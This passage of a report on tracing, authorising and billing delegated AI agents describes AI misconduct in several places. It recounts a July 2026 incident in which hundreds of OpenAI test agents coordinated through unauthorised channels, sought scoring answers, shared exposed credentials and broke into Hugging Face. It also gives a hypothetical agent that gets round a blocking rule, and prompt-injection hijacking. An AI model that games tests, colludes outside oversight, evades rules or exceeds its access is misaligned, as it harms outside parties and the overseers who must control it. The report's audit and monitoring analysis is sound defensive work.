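| Checking a chained token with five delegations | 100 | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Calling a tool over a local connection | 100 for each form | 0.22 ms extra with a compact token, 0.18 ms with a chained one |
| One agent delegating to another, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.35 ms extra, in a total of about 2,749 ms |

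The first delegation adds slightly more to a chained token than later ones, which add 340–380 bytes each. After five delegations, the token is under 2.5 kilobytes, well within the 8-kilobyte limit Prakash gives for the part of a web request that carries it.

The 2.35 milliseconds cover creating the token, delegating once and checking the result. That is 0.086% of the total time, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the model. The "multi-agent deployment" had only two agents and was run ten times on one machine, so it can't show what happens when thousands of agents share a busy network. Even so, the overhead could be fifty times greater and still be under 5% of the original time.

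In the security tests, Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each. In four of them, the attacker used a tool outside the permissions, replayed an expired token, signed with the wrong key or altered the token's text. In the other two, an agent delegated beyond the maximum depth or left the reason for a hand-over blank. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped the first four kinds but not the last two, and a system without signatures stopped none of the six.

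A sceptical engineer might count this as six passed tests, because software that follows fixed rules will usually give the same answer 100 times.

The two attacks that only AIP stopped broke its limit on depth and its requirement to give a reason, neither of which exists in an ordinary token. AIP only checks that the reason field isn't empty, so an agent could hide its purpose by writing "research". Prakash left a comparison with a full OAuth system to future work and didn't test an agent that misused a tool it was allowed to use.

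### How close these designs are to production

Otsuka and colleagues published their review on 28 April 2026, a month after Prakash's paper and before Liu's and Asor's drafts. They concluded that no production-ready standard could trace authority through several agents to the original person in a way that every service along the chain could verify. They also claimed that no deployed protocol could prove, after three or four hand-overs, who had authorised an action.

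This still seems right as a description of what is in use. Prakash hasn't deployed AIP with real users, and the IETF hasn't approved either draft. Services would also have to start requiring these tokens. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. All of them lacked authentication, so they didn't check who was calling and would have had no use for a record of who delegated to whom.

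The review is too pessimistic, however, about recursive delegation, one of the gaps it argues more engineering alone won't close. Much of that gap is the lack of a format for recording the delegation chain and checking that permissions shrink along it, which these designs supply. The cryptography is mostly familiar, and the remaining work is largely the slow process of choosing one format and getting services to adopt it.

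One of the review's objections that is harder to meet is that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so they may not be able to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. Asor's rules handle numbers and lists well, but only if both sides mean the same thing by a name such as `max_rows`.

In Liu's draft, an example of two hand-overs accidentally breaks the draft's own rule. The first policy permits only an action called `cart_op`, and the second permits only `inventory_check`, for item 123. A person can see that checking one item's stock is a smaller job than managing a shopping cart, but taken literally, the second policy permits an action that the first does not. The same section describes a version with ordinary OAuth permissions, in which the access does shrink, from reading the whole inventory to reading one item. People who use the standard will probably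 make the same mistake, since the people writing it did.

### What a valid token leaves unproved

A valid token can show that the searcher had permission to request a sales table, but not that the searcher requested the right table, read it correctly or reported it honestly. An investigator would still have to use logs to reconstruct what the searcher did.

A token also stays valid when a prompt injection takes over the agent, because the searcher's key and signatures still work. Shrinking permissions limit the damage, since a hijacked searcher that may only search can't send email. But a valid token can still permit a dangerous combination, such as reading confidential files and emailing outsiders.

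In AIP, the agent that did the work writes the completion block itself. The block's signature shows who made the claim, and its fingerprint can show later whether somebody altered the report, but neither shows that the report is correct. The agent that delegated the work, or an outside checker, can add a signature to confirm the result, though Prakash makes this optional.

A valid token also doesn't show that every sub-agent is on record. The searcher could start ten helpers from the command line and send their requests under its own name, and the statistics office would see only an unusually large number of requests from one searcher. Asor's check for a private key stops a thief who has only copied the token, but the searcher can give its helpers the key.

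The count can also be too high. AIP lets an orchestrator create an identity for each temporary sub-agent by generating a key pair, without registering it anywhere. This is convenient, but a single program could generate fifty key pairs and use a different one for each request. A service that counts identities would then count fifty sub-agents.

Secure hardware could help by tying a credential to one running copy of a program. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can set up the same protected environment on several machines, so tying credentials to hardware makes extra copies more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

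## Tracing a sub-agent's action back to the original task

An access token that names the whole delegation chain helps a service decide whether to accept a request. An investigator usually starts later, with a list of past events. Suppose a confidential price forecast has reached someone outside the company, and a manager wants to know whose request led to the leak. Even if the logs correctly record every file the agents opened and every email they sent, they may not show who made that request.

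### What ordinary logs leave out

An ordinary audit log records who acted, what they did, which file or account they did it to, when, and whether it worked. It doesn't record which delegation led to each action. Mishra and Sharad proved that the same log can therefore fit more than one assignment of actions to delegations. With six actions and two delegations that each led to at least one action, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible assignments. All of them are consistent with the log, though some may look far-fetched.

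Better identities don't necessarily make actions easier to trace. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes workflows that have a valid identity at every hand-over but keep no link back to the task a person authorised.

Many companies also use tracing, which gives related actions a shared identifier and records which call triggered which. Tracing links actions by cause, but a task can consist of actions that didn't cause one another. A searcher that runs four searches at once and retries two of them may leave six separate traces for one task. A single trace can also contain work done under several delegations.

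The obvious way to trace an action to its original task is to label every action with a session or task number. Mishra and Sharad object that a task can spread across programs with their own sessions, that a retry may open a new session, and that a number alone can't show that one task grew out of another. Passing the same number to every program and every retry largely solves the first two problems. The third requires a record of which task started which.

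### Two searchers and one file

Suppose Ana asks for the heat pump briefing while her colleague Ben asks another agent to compare the company's prices with its competitors'. Each request leads to a searcher. Both searchers run the same program under the same company account, and the log shows this:

| Event | Time | Account | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:00:02 | searcher | Read `forecast.xlsx` | T1 |
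| 2 | 15:00:04 | searcher | Read `forecast.xlsx` | T2 |
| 3 | 15:00:09 | searcher | Emailed an outside address | T3 |

The email program started its own trace, so its trace ID, T3, matches neither of the other traces. The file name doesn't show which searcher sent the email, because both read the file. The email came sooner after the second read than after the first, but either searcher could have sent it.

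Now add a record of the delegation, made when each action happened:

| Event | Delegation | Parent delegation | Principal | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H2 | H1 | Ana | searcher-17 |
| 2 | P2 | P1 | Ben | searcher-18 |
| 3 | H2 | H1 | Ana | searcher-17 |

The email belongs to Ana's briefing. Here, the principal's name alone would have distinguished the tasks, but not if Ana had made both requests. The instance would also have distinguished them, unless one searcher was serving both tasks. Only the delegation identifier works in all of these cases.

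### How CIM attaches and follows the identifiers

Mishra and Sharad's Common Information Model (CIM) is a format for such records. Each record must include the time, an event identifier, the delegation, the principal, the agent's name, the tool and the type of action. The parent delegation, the instance, the file and the trace are optional.

A gateway between the agents and their tools fills in these fields. When Ana makes her request, the gateway creates a delegation identifier and ties it to her verified login. It attaches the identifier to every tool call made for that request. A sub-agent either inherits the identifier or gets a new one, and the gateway records the old one as its parent. The gateway also translates each tool's commands into common terms, so that adding a collaborator in one program and creating a public link in another both appear as "share". It doesn't need to read prompts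 or files to do this.

If a tool call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unknown. It doesn't accept an identifier just because an agent supplies it, since a hijacked searcher could put Ben's identifier on Ana's email.

To rebuild the task, an investigator starts with the email, finds H2, and follows the parent field up to H1 and Ana. The investigator then collects every delegation descended from H1 and all the events recorded under them. These events show what the briefing task did in every connected tool, and grouping them by instance shows which sub-agent took each action.

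That grouping also lets a company count sub-agents, but only if the gateway fills in the optional fields. Fifty searchers that inherit one identifier look like a single searcher if the instance field is empty, and fifty with their own identifiers look like unrelated tasks if the parent field is empty. A company that wants to trace or count sub-agents should require both fields. Even then, a sub-agent that never uses a tool may leave no record, because recording launches is also optional.

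The same records can show when an agent's actions no longer serve the original task. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a widely read chat channel. Software could flag the first time a task accesses a new kind of data without a new approval.

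### What the evaluation of CIM measures

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. They ran each of three workloads 3,000 times. In the first, an agent read from several tools in parallel; in the second, agents launched other agents; in the third, an agent kept retrying and changing course. Only 60–80% of events had a trace identifier, as often happens when some tools don't support tracing.

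They compared CIM with three ways of rebuilding tasks without delegation identifiers. One grouped events by trace, one grouped events that happened close together, and one combined both with details of the user, agent and tool. The measure was recall, the share of a task's events that a method found. The table gives the median, with the fifth percentile in brackets, which shows how badly the method did on its hardest tasks:

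| Workload | By trace | By time | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parallel reading | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Agents launching agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Retries | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

Grouping by trace failed badly because it split the median task into 35 disconnected pieces in the first workload and 55 in the third. This is the most useful result in the evaluation because it shows that a trace may correspond poorly to a task.

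CIM found 100% of the events that passed through its gateway, but this was almost guaranteed because the evaluation used the gateway's own records as the ground truth. The gateway covered about 80% of tool calls in the simulation, and the score doesn't measure CIM's performance on the rest.

The combined method also appears to have perfect recall, which seems to weaken the argument that investigators need CIM. But recall doesn't penalise a method for including events from other tasks, so putting every event in the company into one group would score 100%. The paper doesn't report precision, the share of a group's events that belong there, which would reveal this problem. The text also attributes the 79% to the combined method, while the results table lists it under grouping by time, so it's hard to tell how badly the alternatives perform.

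The workload with sub-agents is the least informative because each of its tasks produced a single connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad acknowledge is a coincidence of the setup. The evaluation therefore barely tests cases where sub-agents' traces are disconnected. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of evidence behind an agent's work, so other researchers haven't filled this gap.

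CIM's overhead is small. In a separate test with real tool calls, it increased each record from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. But at the top of the simulation's range, two million delegations a day with 500 events each, the extra bytes would come to about 247 gigabytes a day. Searches took about as long to run as before, but could be written in one to three steps instead of six to 14.

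CIM can't record what bypasses the gateway. Mishra and Sharad argue that if a tool on the company's list produces no records, that gap is a clue. This is reasonable where all traffic has to pass through the gateway. Elsewhere, a tool may have no records because the task didn't need it.

A user can also split a suspicious job into ten requests that each read one document and an eleventh that shares the results. Each delegation looks harmless on its own, but a search by principal would find all eleven. A threshold on documents read per delegation would also miss the split job, so it would be better to apply the threshold to the total read for each principal.

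### SARC's attribution record

CIM can link the email to Ana's task, but its basic record doesn't show whether the searcher was allowed to send it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a log entry that does. SARC stands for State, Action Space, Reward and Constraints, and is a design for checking agents' actions against rules as they work. Each log entry includes an attribution record with six parts. For Ana's email, it might contain this:

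| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and call chain | The person and every agent down to the one acting | Ana, orchestrator, researcher, searcher |
| Planner | The agent that chose the action | Researcher |
| Executor | The agent that called the tool | Searcher |
| Tool | The tool it called | Company email |
| Authority | What everyone in the chain was allowed to do | Send email, but no confidential files |
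| Constraints evaluated | The rules checked, with their results | Recipient check passed |

The log records the planner and executor separately because the searcher may only have carried out the researcher's instruction. A log with a single "agent" column would list only the searcher, and the company might spend a week fixing the searcher's prompt instead of the researcher's.

The last part shows whether the action passed a rule or nobody checked that rule. Here, the software checked the recipient but not whether the attachment was confidential, which would explain the leak. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, no number of other entries can show whether an agent followed the rule. For example, if a company requires approval for outside emails but doesn't log approvals, it can't tell from the log whether an email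 was approved.

The six parts still don't replace a delegation identifier, because two tasks that Ana runs through the same three agents have the same call chain. SARC separates the tasks by their position in a tree. The orchestrator creates a new node whenever it hands over a subtask and attaches all of the sub-agent's records under that node.

### When a parent keeps only a summary

The instruction for attaching those records ends with the words "do not summarize". Besanson has good reason to insist. Suppose the researcher's log contains only the sentence "The searcher confirmed the forecast with an outside expert." The full record might be this:

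1. The searcher tried to email the forecast, and a rule blocked it.
2. The searcher pasted the figures into a new email without the file.
3. A manager approved the new email.
4. The email program sent it.

The summary is true, but it omits which instance sent the email, with which tool and under whose authority. It also doesn't show that the searcher got around a rule, or that the manager may not have known about the first attempt. Nian and colleagues use a similar case to argue that logs have to include blocked attempts and approvals. Without them, an investigator can't tell an ordinary email from one that an agent rewrote to evade a check.

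Claude Code and OpenClaw normally pass only a sub-agent's final report to its parent, so developers need to save each sub-agent's actions outside the parent's conversation.

If the logs are gone, the final text might still contain evidence. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), agents leave a signal in the text they write, and a trusted auditor can later use each agent's key to determine which agent wrote each part. For the leaked forecast, this could show which agent wrote the email but not which files it had read.

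SARC leaves one large problem unsolved. Besanson warns that when an agent can decide during a task whether to launch another, an attacker who influences that decision could lengthen the chain until it is hard to follow. All the products described earlier let agents make this decision, so this is the normal case. The reported tests simulated a purchasing task, with 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs, and measured how well different controls stopped improper orders. The results have little bearing on whether anyone could trace a deep tree of agents.

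### When B vouches for C

Saving every sub-agent's records makes tracing possible only if somebody can collect them. Company A's agent may hire company B's agent, which may hire company C's, without A having any access to C's agent. B may not even want A to know who its supplier is.

When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that B monitor C and vouch for its work. In a signed report, B tells A, for example, that C completed its subtask with a quality score of 0.87 and used five GPU-hours. When B delivers the finished work, it also passes on C's signed statement. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly.

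As with AIP's completion blocks, a valid signature doesn't make the report true. Suppose C invents two sales figures, and B compares only the totals before awarding the 0.87. B has made an honest mistake, but every signature is still valid. Such mistakes accumulate along a chain. If each report has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four reports in a chain are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

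A dishonest B could also report five GPU-hours when C used two and charge A for the difference, or omit that C passed the work to D. It could do the work itself and sign as C with a key it generated. Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this danger, listing corrupted monitoring updates among the ways an agent could attack the one that hired it.

They reply that a trusted third party can certify B's monitoring. Certification works fairly well if B is mistaken, because a competent certifier should notice that B compares only totals. It works less well if B is dishonest or is compromised later, because B could monitor C carefully during the certifier's test and lie afterwards. The certifier would need to keep comparing some of B's reports with C's original logs, which B must not be able to change.

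Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist such changes. In the lowest-ranked logs, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. Logs that only allow new entries rank next, followed by logs in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an entry breaks the links after it. Signed logs rank highest because an outsider can check them without relying on the system that produced them. Checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds in their tests, so speed is not a good reason to skip these measures.

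Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a long chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person for new authority. Accepting liability would give B's operator a strong reason to check C's work, provided the operator could afford to pay. These proposals are still conceptual. A2A, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, has no standard place for a chain of signatures and requires no further checks once a task is marked as complete.

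### Cause and legal responsibility

Suppose complete records show that Ana's searcher emailed the forecast after reading a web page with hidden instructions to do so. Because the searcher was using Ana's authority, CIM attributes the email to her delegation, whether or not she wanted it sent. But the cause was the web page, perhaps helped by a vague instruction from the researcher.

An investigator has to find the cause in what the searcher read and wrote beforehand, but CIM is designed not to require anyone to keep that record. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats finding the cause as a separate problem, whose answer depends on the auditor's question. For example, the policy that led the searcher to send an email may be in a different part of its history from the source of the address it used.

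Information can also cross from one task to another. If Ben's searcher had copied the forecast into a shared folder and Ana's searcher had emailed that copy, the email would still belong to Ana's task, even though the leak began in Ben's task.

Neither record determines who is legally responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts between companies. Suppose A hires B, B hires C, and C's error costs A money. A would claim against B, and B could then claim against C. B would still be liable to A even if the logs proved that C caused the whole loss.

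This doesn't apply well to sub-agents inside one company. The orchestrator has no contract with the searcher, and neither has any money. A court would more likely look at the company, the attacker, or the software supplier, and ask what each had promised and whether it took reasonable care. Good records would help answer those questions, but Ana's name in the principal field doesn't make her liable.

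### Charging the originating agent

It is easier to assign costs to an agent than to assign blame. A model call costs the number of input tokens times their price, plus the number of output tokens times theirs. *MeterRouter* (2026) adds up these costs across all the agents in a system, using the token counts that the model provider reports. To charge the originating agent, the operator adds up the cost of every call in that agent's delegation tree, plus any tool fees.

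Suppose the searcher in the heat pump example spends $1.40 on model calls and $0.25 on a database:

| Agent | Its own cost | Including its descendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Searcher | $1.65 | $1.65 |
| Researcher | $0.90 | $2.55 |
| Orchestrator | $0.60 | $3.15 |

The originating agent's bill is $3.15. Adding up the right-hand column instead would give $7.35, because that total would include the searcher's costs three times and the researcher's twice. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for controlling the cost of programming agents, avoids this kind of error by charging each supporting model call only once, to the task that triggered it. The bill should also include failed calls and retries, since the provider may charge for them even if they produced nothing useful.

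CIM's records would need additions before an operator could use them for billing. The basic format has no field for tokens or prices, and the gateway covers only tool calls, while much of the cost comes from model calls. The operator would have to send model calls through the gateway as well, or attach the delegation identifier to the provider's usage records. Similar tools already exist. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), the ClawTrace system links token costs to model, tool and sub-agent calls, and records each call's parent.

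The total doesn't show which agent caused the expense. If the researcher gives the searcher 50 pages of background it doesn't need, the tokens for those pages are counted as the searcher's input. *Total Cost of Agency* (2026) points out that common monitoring products report a call's input tokens as a single figure, which hides how many came from stored material added to the prompt. Its method counts those tokens separately. The total charged to the originating agent stays the same, but the operator learns that the researcher needs fixing.

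The company has to decide how to divide the cost of shared work, because the records alone don't determine a fair split. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed. If the two searchers put the same forecast into their prompts and the provider could reuse it, the provider might charge full price for the first request and less for the second, only because the first arrived two seconds earlier. The company could leave the charges as they are, which matches the provider's bill, or split the total equally between Ana's task and Ben's.

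When agents belong to different companies, the operator of the originating agent may be unable to measure their usage directly. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) leaves open who should pay when five agents each fetch content from ten sources for one user's task. Charging the originating agent would put all 50 fetches on one bill. But if some of those agents belong to B or C, the operator of A has to rely on B's and C's usage reports, and B earns more by reporting five GPU-hours than by reporting two.

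## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: copies that acted together

The methods described so far track launches and hand-overs. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, and as far as the published reports show, none had launched another.

Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described how the agents had worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

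### July 2026 in dates

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had one task and was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment. Some tasks seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
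|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI starts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents begin leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and one sets up the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join the attack |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
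| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. The attackers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

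The two reports differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues write in one place that the tests started on 8 July, but their own timeline and OpenAI's both give 7 July. Wijk and colleagues also mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI's count is probably more accurate, because the outside investigators focused on the agents' behaviour and relied on the two companies for some of the technical history.

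The reports also differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the test would score them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most agents had both motives. An AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work closely.

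### Separate launches, mostly of one model

OpenAI's test system launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The research model's share was lower among transcripts from all agents that had used the message board, at 1,074 of 1,196, or about 90%.

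OpenAI's models can launch a few sub-agents when they have an official collaboration tool. OpenAI contrasts this with the incident, in which agents with independent tasks found each other through an improvised channel. Neither report describes any of these agents launching a sub-agent, though neither rules it out. The test system probably started each one separately, which would make each an originating agent.

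OpenAI suspects that training with the official tool partly explains why the copies acted together. This training rewards agents for collaborating in a delegation tree, and in rare cases some models then learned to collaborate through other channels when the tool was switched off.

### Why a delegation tree would have shown nothing

Each of the 1,200 agents on the message board was at depth 0 with a fan-out of zero, so the depth limits in OpenClaw and Claude Code, or even a complete ban on sub-agents, would have made no difference. Claude Code's cap on running sub-agents and Muruaga's shared budget would not have constrained the group either, because both apply per session and each agent had its own session.

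The test system was an ordinary program, and treating it as the attackers' common parent would link far too many agents. It would connect the attackers to every other agent in the tests, most of which never used the message board. Even if there were only 20,000 agents in total, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them.

The objection is partly right, because a limit on the test system itself might have helped. Wijk and colleagues think the agents could take on such ambitious projects partly because so many were running at once, some with enough budget to continue for days. But that limit would apply to how many agents an operator runs side by side, and none of the settings for sub-agents control that number.

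The agents delegated work by message. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. The investigators could draw these assignments as a tree.

That tree gives much less control than a tree of launches. The coordinator couldn't take away another agent's tools, set its budget or shut it down, and an agent could accept work from several coordinators or ignore them all. Stopping the coordinator would therefore not have stopped the agents below it, whereas cancelling an orchestrator in OpenClaw does. Assignments also explain only some of the participation. Of the 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 25 had an assignment or an agreed division of labour among their reasons.

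A record of which agents had written and read each message showed the link. Wijk and colleagues matched messages with the transcripts of both the sender and the reader, which produced a network with many crossing connections. Tracing each action back to its original task would have ended at about 1,200 test runs without showing the link.

### Counting the same event

How many agents attacked Hugging Face depends on the unit, and each unit is good for something different:

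| Unit | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---|
| Instances in the tests | Tens of thousands | How many agents could have become involved? |
| Participants on the message board | About 1,200 | How far did the contact spread? |
| Participants in the attack | About 700 | How many instances took part? |
| Models | 2 | Which models need retraining or shutting down? |
| Shared channels | 1 main board | Where could somebody have noticed the group? |
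| Operators | 1 | Who could stop all of it, and who has to answer for it? |

Of these, the count by channel would have given the earliest useful warning. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. A rule that flagged any channel with more than 50 agents would have gone off about two days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. A rule that flagged any agent with more than 50 sub-agents would never have gone off.

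However, a channel is a poor way to define a group over time. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had made new ones by the end of 8 July. Agents also used more than one channel. Most of the messages went through the main board, but OpenAI later disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The message count also depends on what counts as a message. The investigators' copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that the investigators had to join together to reach the figure of 70,000.

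OpenAI used the count by model to contain the incident. By 23 July it had shut down the work running on the research model's family and locked away the models' parameters. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Stopping only the 700 attackers would have left the same model able to attack again in the next test.

The attack on Hugging Face involved only two models. On 19 July, however, agents running a third model in a separate test regained access to OpenAI's internal systems by using material that the earlier agents had left behind. A rule that grouped agents by model would have treated this as unrelated to the earlier agents' activity.

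Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He used the singular for what turned out to be hundreds of instances. Treating them as a single attacker made sense for Hugging Face, which needed to close the security hole and find out whom to call. But it describes their behaviour less accurately, because the caution he noticed may have belonged to only some of the instances.

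A count of the participants doesn't show that some were more important than others. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and it picked out eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, so nobody can tell how the rest would have managed without their coordinators.

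### Agents that refused

The whole group could reasonably be treated as one agent. Nearly all of its members were copies of one model, and over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined the attack. The agent that set up the board passed its notes to a newer copy with the same task and a larger budget, which carried on the work. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

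Even so, at least one agent refused to take part. It worked out that another agent had uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, concluded that this was malicious, and decided to stay away. Other agents objected to parts of the attack:

- One had access that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It held back from doing so for ethical reasons, but continued with the rest of the attack.
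- Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first one dropped it.

These cases were rare, and Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but some had stopped running before it began, so they can't all be counted as refusals.

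Still, one clear refusal makes it harder to count the group as a single agent, because that agent would have both attacked Hugging Face and declined to. A person torn between two choices usually acts on only one. Here, instances with separate histories acted on both decisions at the same time, and an investigator who recorded only the majority's decision would be wrong about the instance that refused.

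The agents also had to persuade one another. One promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours until another pressed it to keep its promise. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had published keys by the end of the day. The signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which instance held it. Most messages were unsigned.

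The incident seems best described as one coordinated attack by many agents. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the law should treat them as one agent because they shared a goal.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests that evening, though they hadn't yet connected the alert with Hugging Face.

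The link between OpenAI's agents and the incident at Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

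*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a shorter version, in which OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that they no longer worked. This agrees with OpenAI's report but leaves out the server name and the storage account. Those pointed to OpenAI much more clearly than the credentials did, because many people could have found the credentials exposed on the internet.

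Linking the attack to an operator took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure and didn't require identifying any individual instance. Linking messages to particular instances took until mid-August. The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI could trace only 25% of roughly 300 messages about the attack to an agent in that set. After OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them and found the likely author of another six.

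Some of the agents' records were unreliable, so it is safest to attribute actions using logs that the agents couldn't change, or using matching records from two organisations, as with OpenAI's and Hugging Face's files.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two originally planned. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their own report gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, and they are the better source on their own agreement. The discrepancy makes little practical difference because nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

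The terms are open to criticism because OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates, supplied the evidence and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

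The agreement also left out some of the most important questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had responded, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own report, and the outside investigators had no mandate to investigate how OpenAI handled the warnings.

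Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They write that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice, gave them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let them state where it had removed anything important.

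Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, often with large trees of sub-agents under them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A simple text search could find the 1,200 participants, the agents that had used the board, but the count of 700 attackers depends on the model's reading of each transcript and is therefore less certain.

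### OpenAI's changes up to late August

Many of the agents had used the same login for the internal service. OpenAI removed that login from new work on 5 and 6 July, before the attack. The agents were communicating again two days later, so ending shared logins is not enough by itself.

Most of the later changes concern monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists communication through unauthorised channels among the things that went wrong, and the technical report sets out several responses:

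- Automated monitors now check the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's most advanced models during training and tests. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign.
- New rules for handling incidents will treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate test runs, as a reason to escalate.
- OpenAI is building a tool that can halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task.
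- It is expanding its training to make agents harder to influence through unverified channels.

Of the listed changes, the tool for halting tests is the most relevant to a group of agents that don't share a parent, because it could stop all the agents on ExploitGym without anyone working out which ones had been in contact. The rule about coordination is the only one that treats the link between agents as a warning sign in itself. The plan doesn't mention giving each agent a separate identifier or limiting how many agents may share a service.

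OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company built these monitors knowing what to look for.

An alert also has to lead to action. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under the new rules, OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

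## How financial rules add up linked accounts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no common parent, but one company was running all of them. Financial regulators have a similar problem, because a trader can spread a large holding over several accounts and a person can split a large sum of cash into several deposits. Chan and colleagues mention one solution when they discuss privacy. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers. The 2024 proposal doesn't apply this to sub-agents, but it's an obvious place to look for a way to count them.

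### One trader with several brokers

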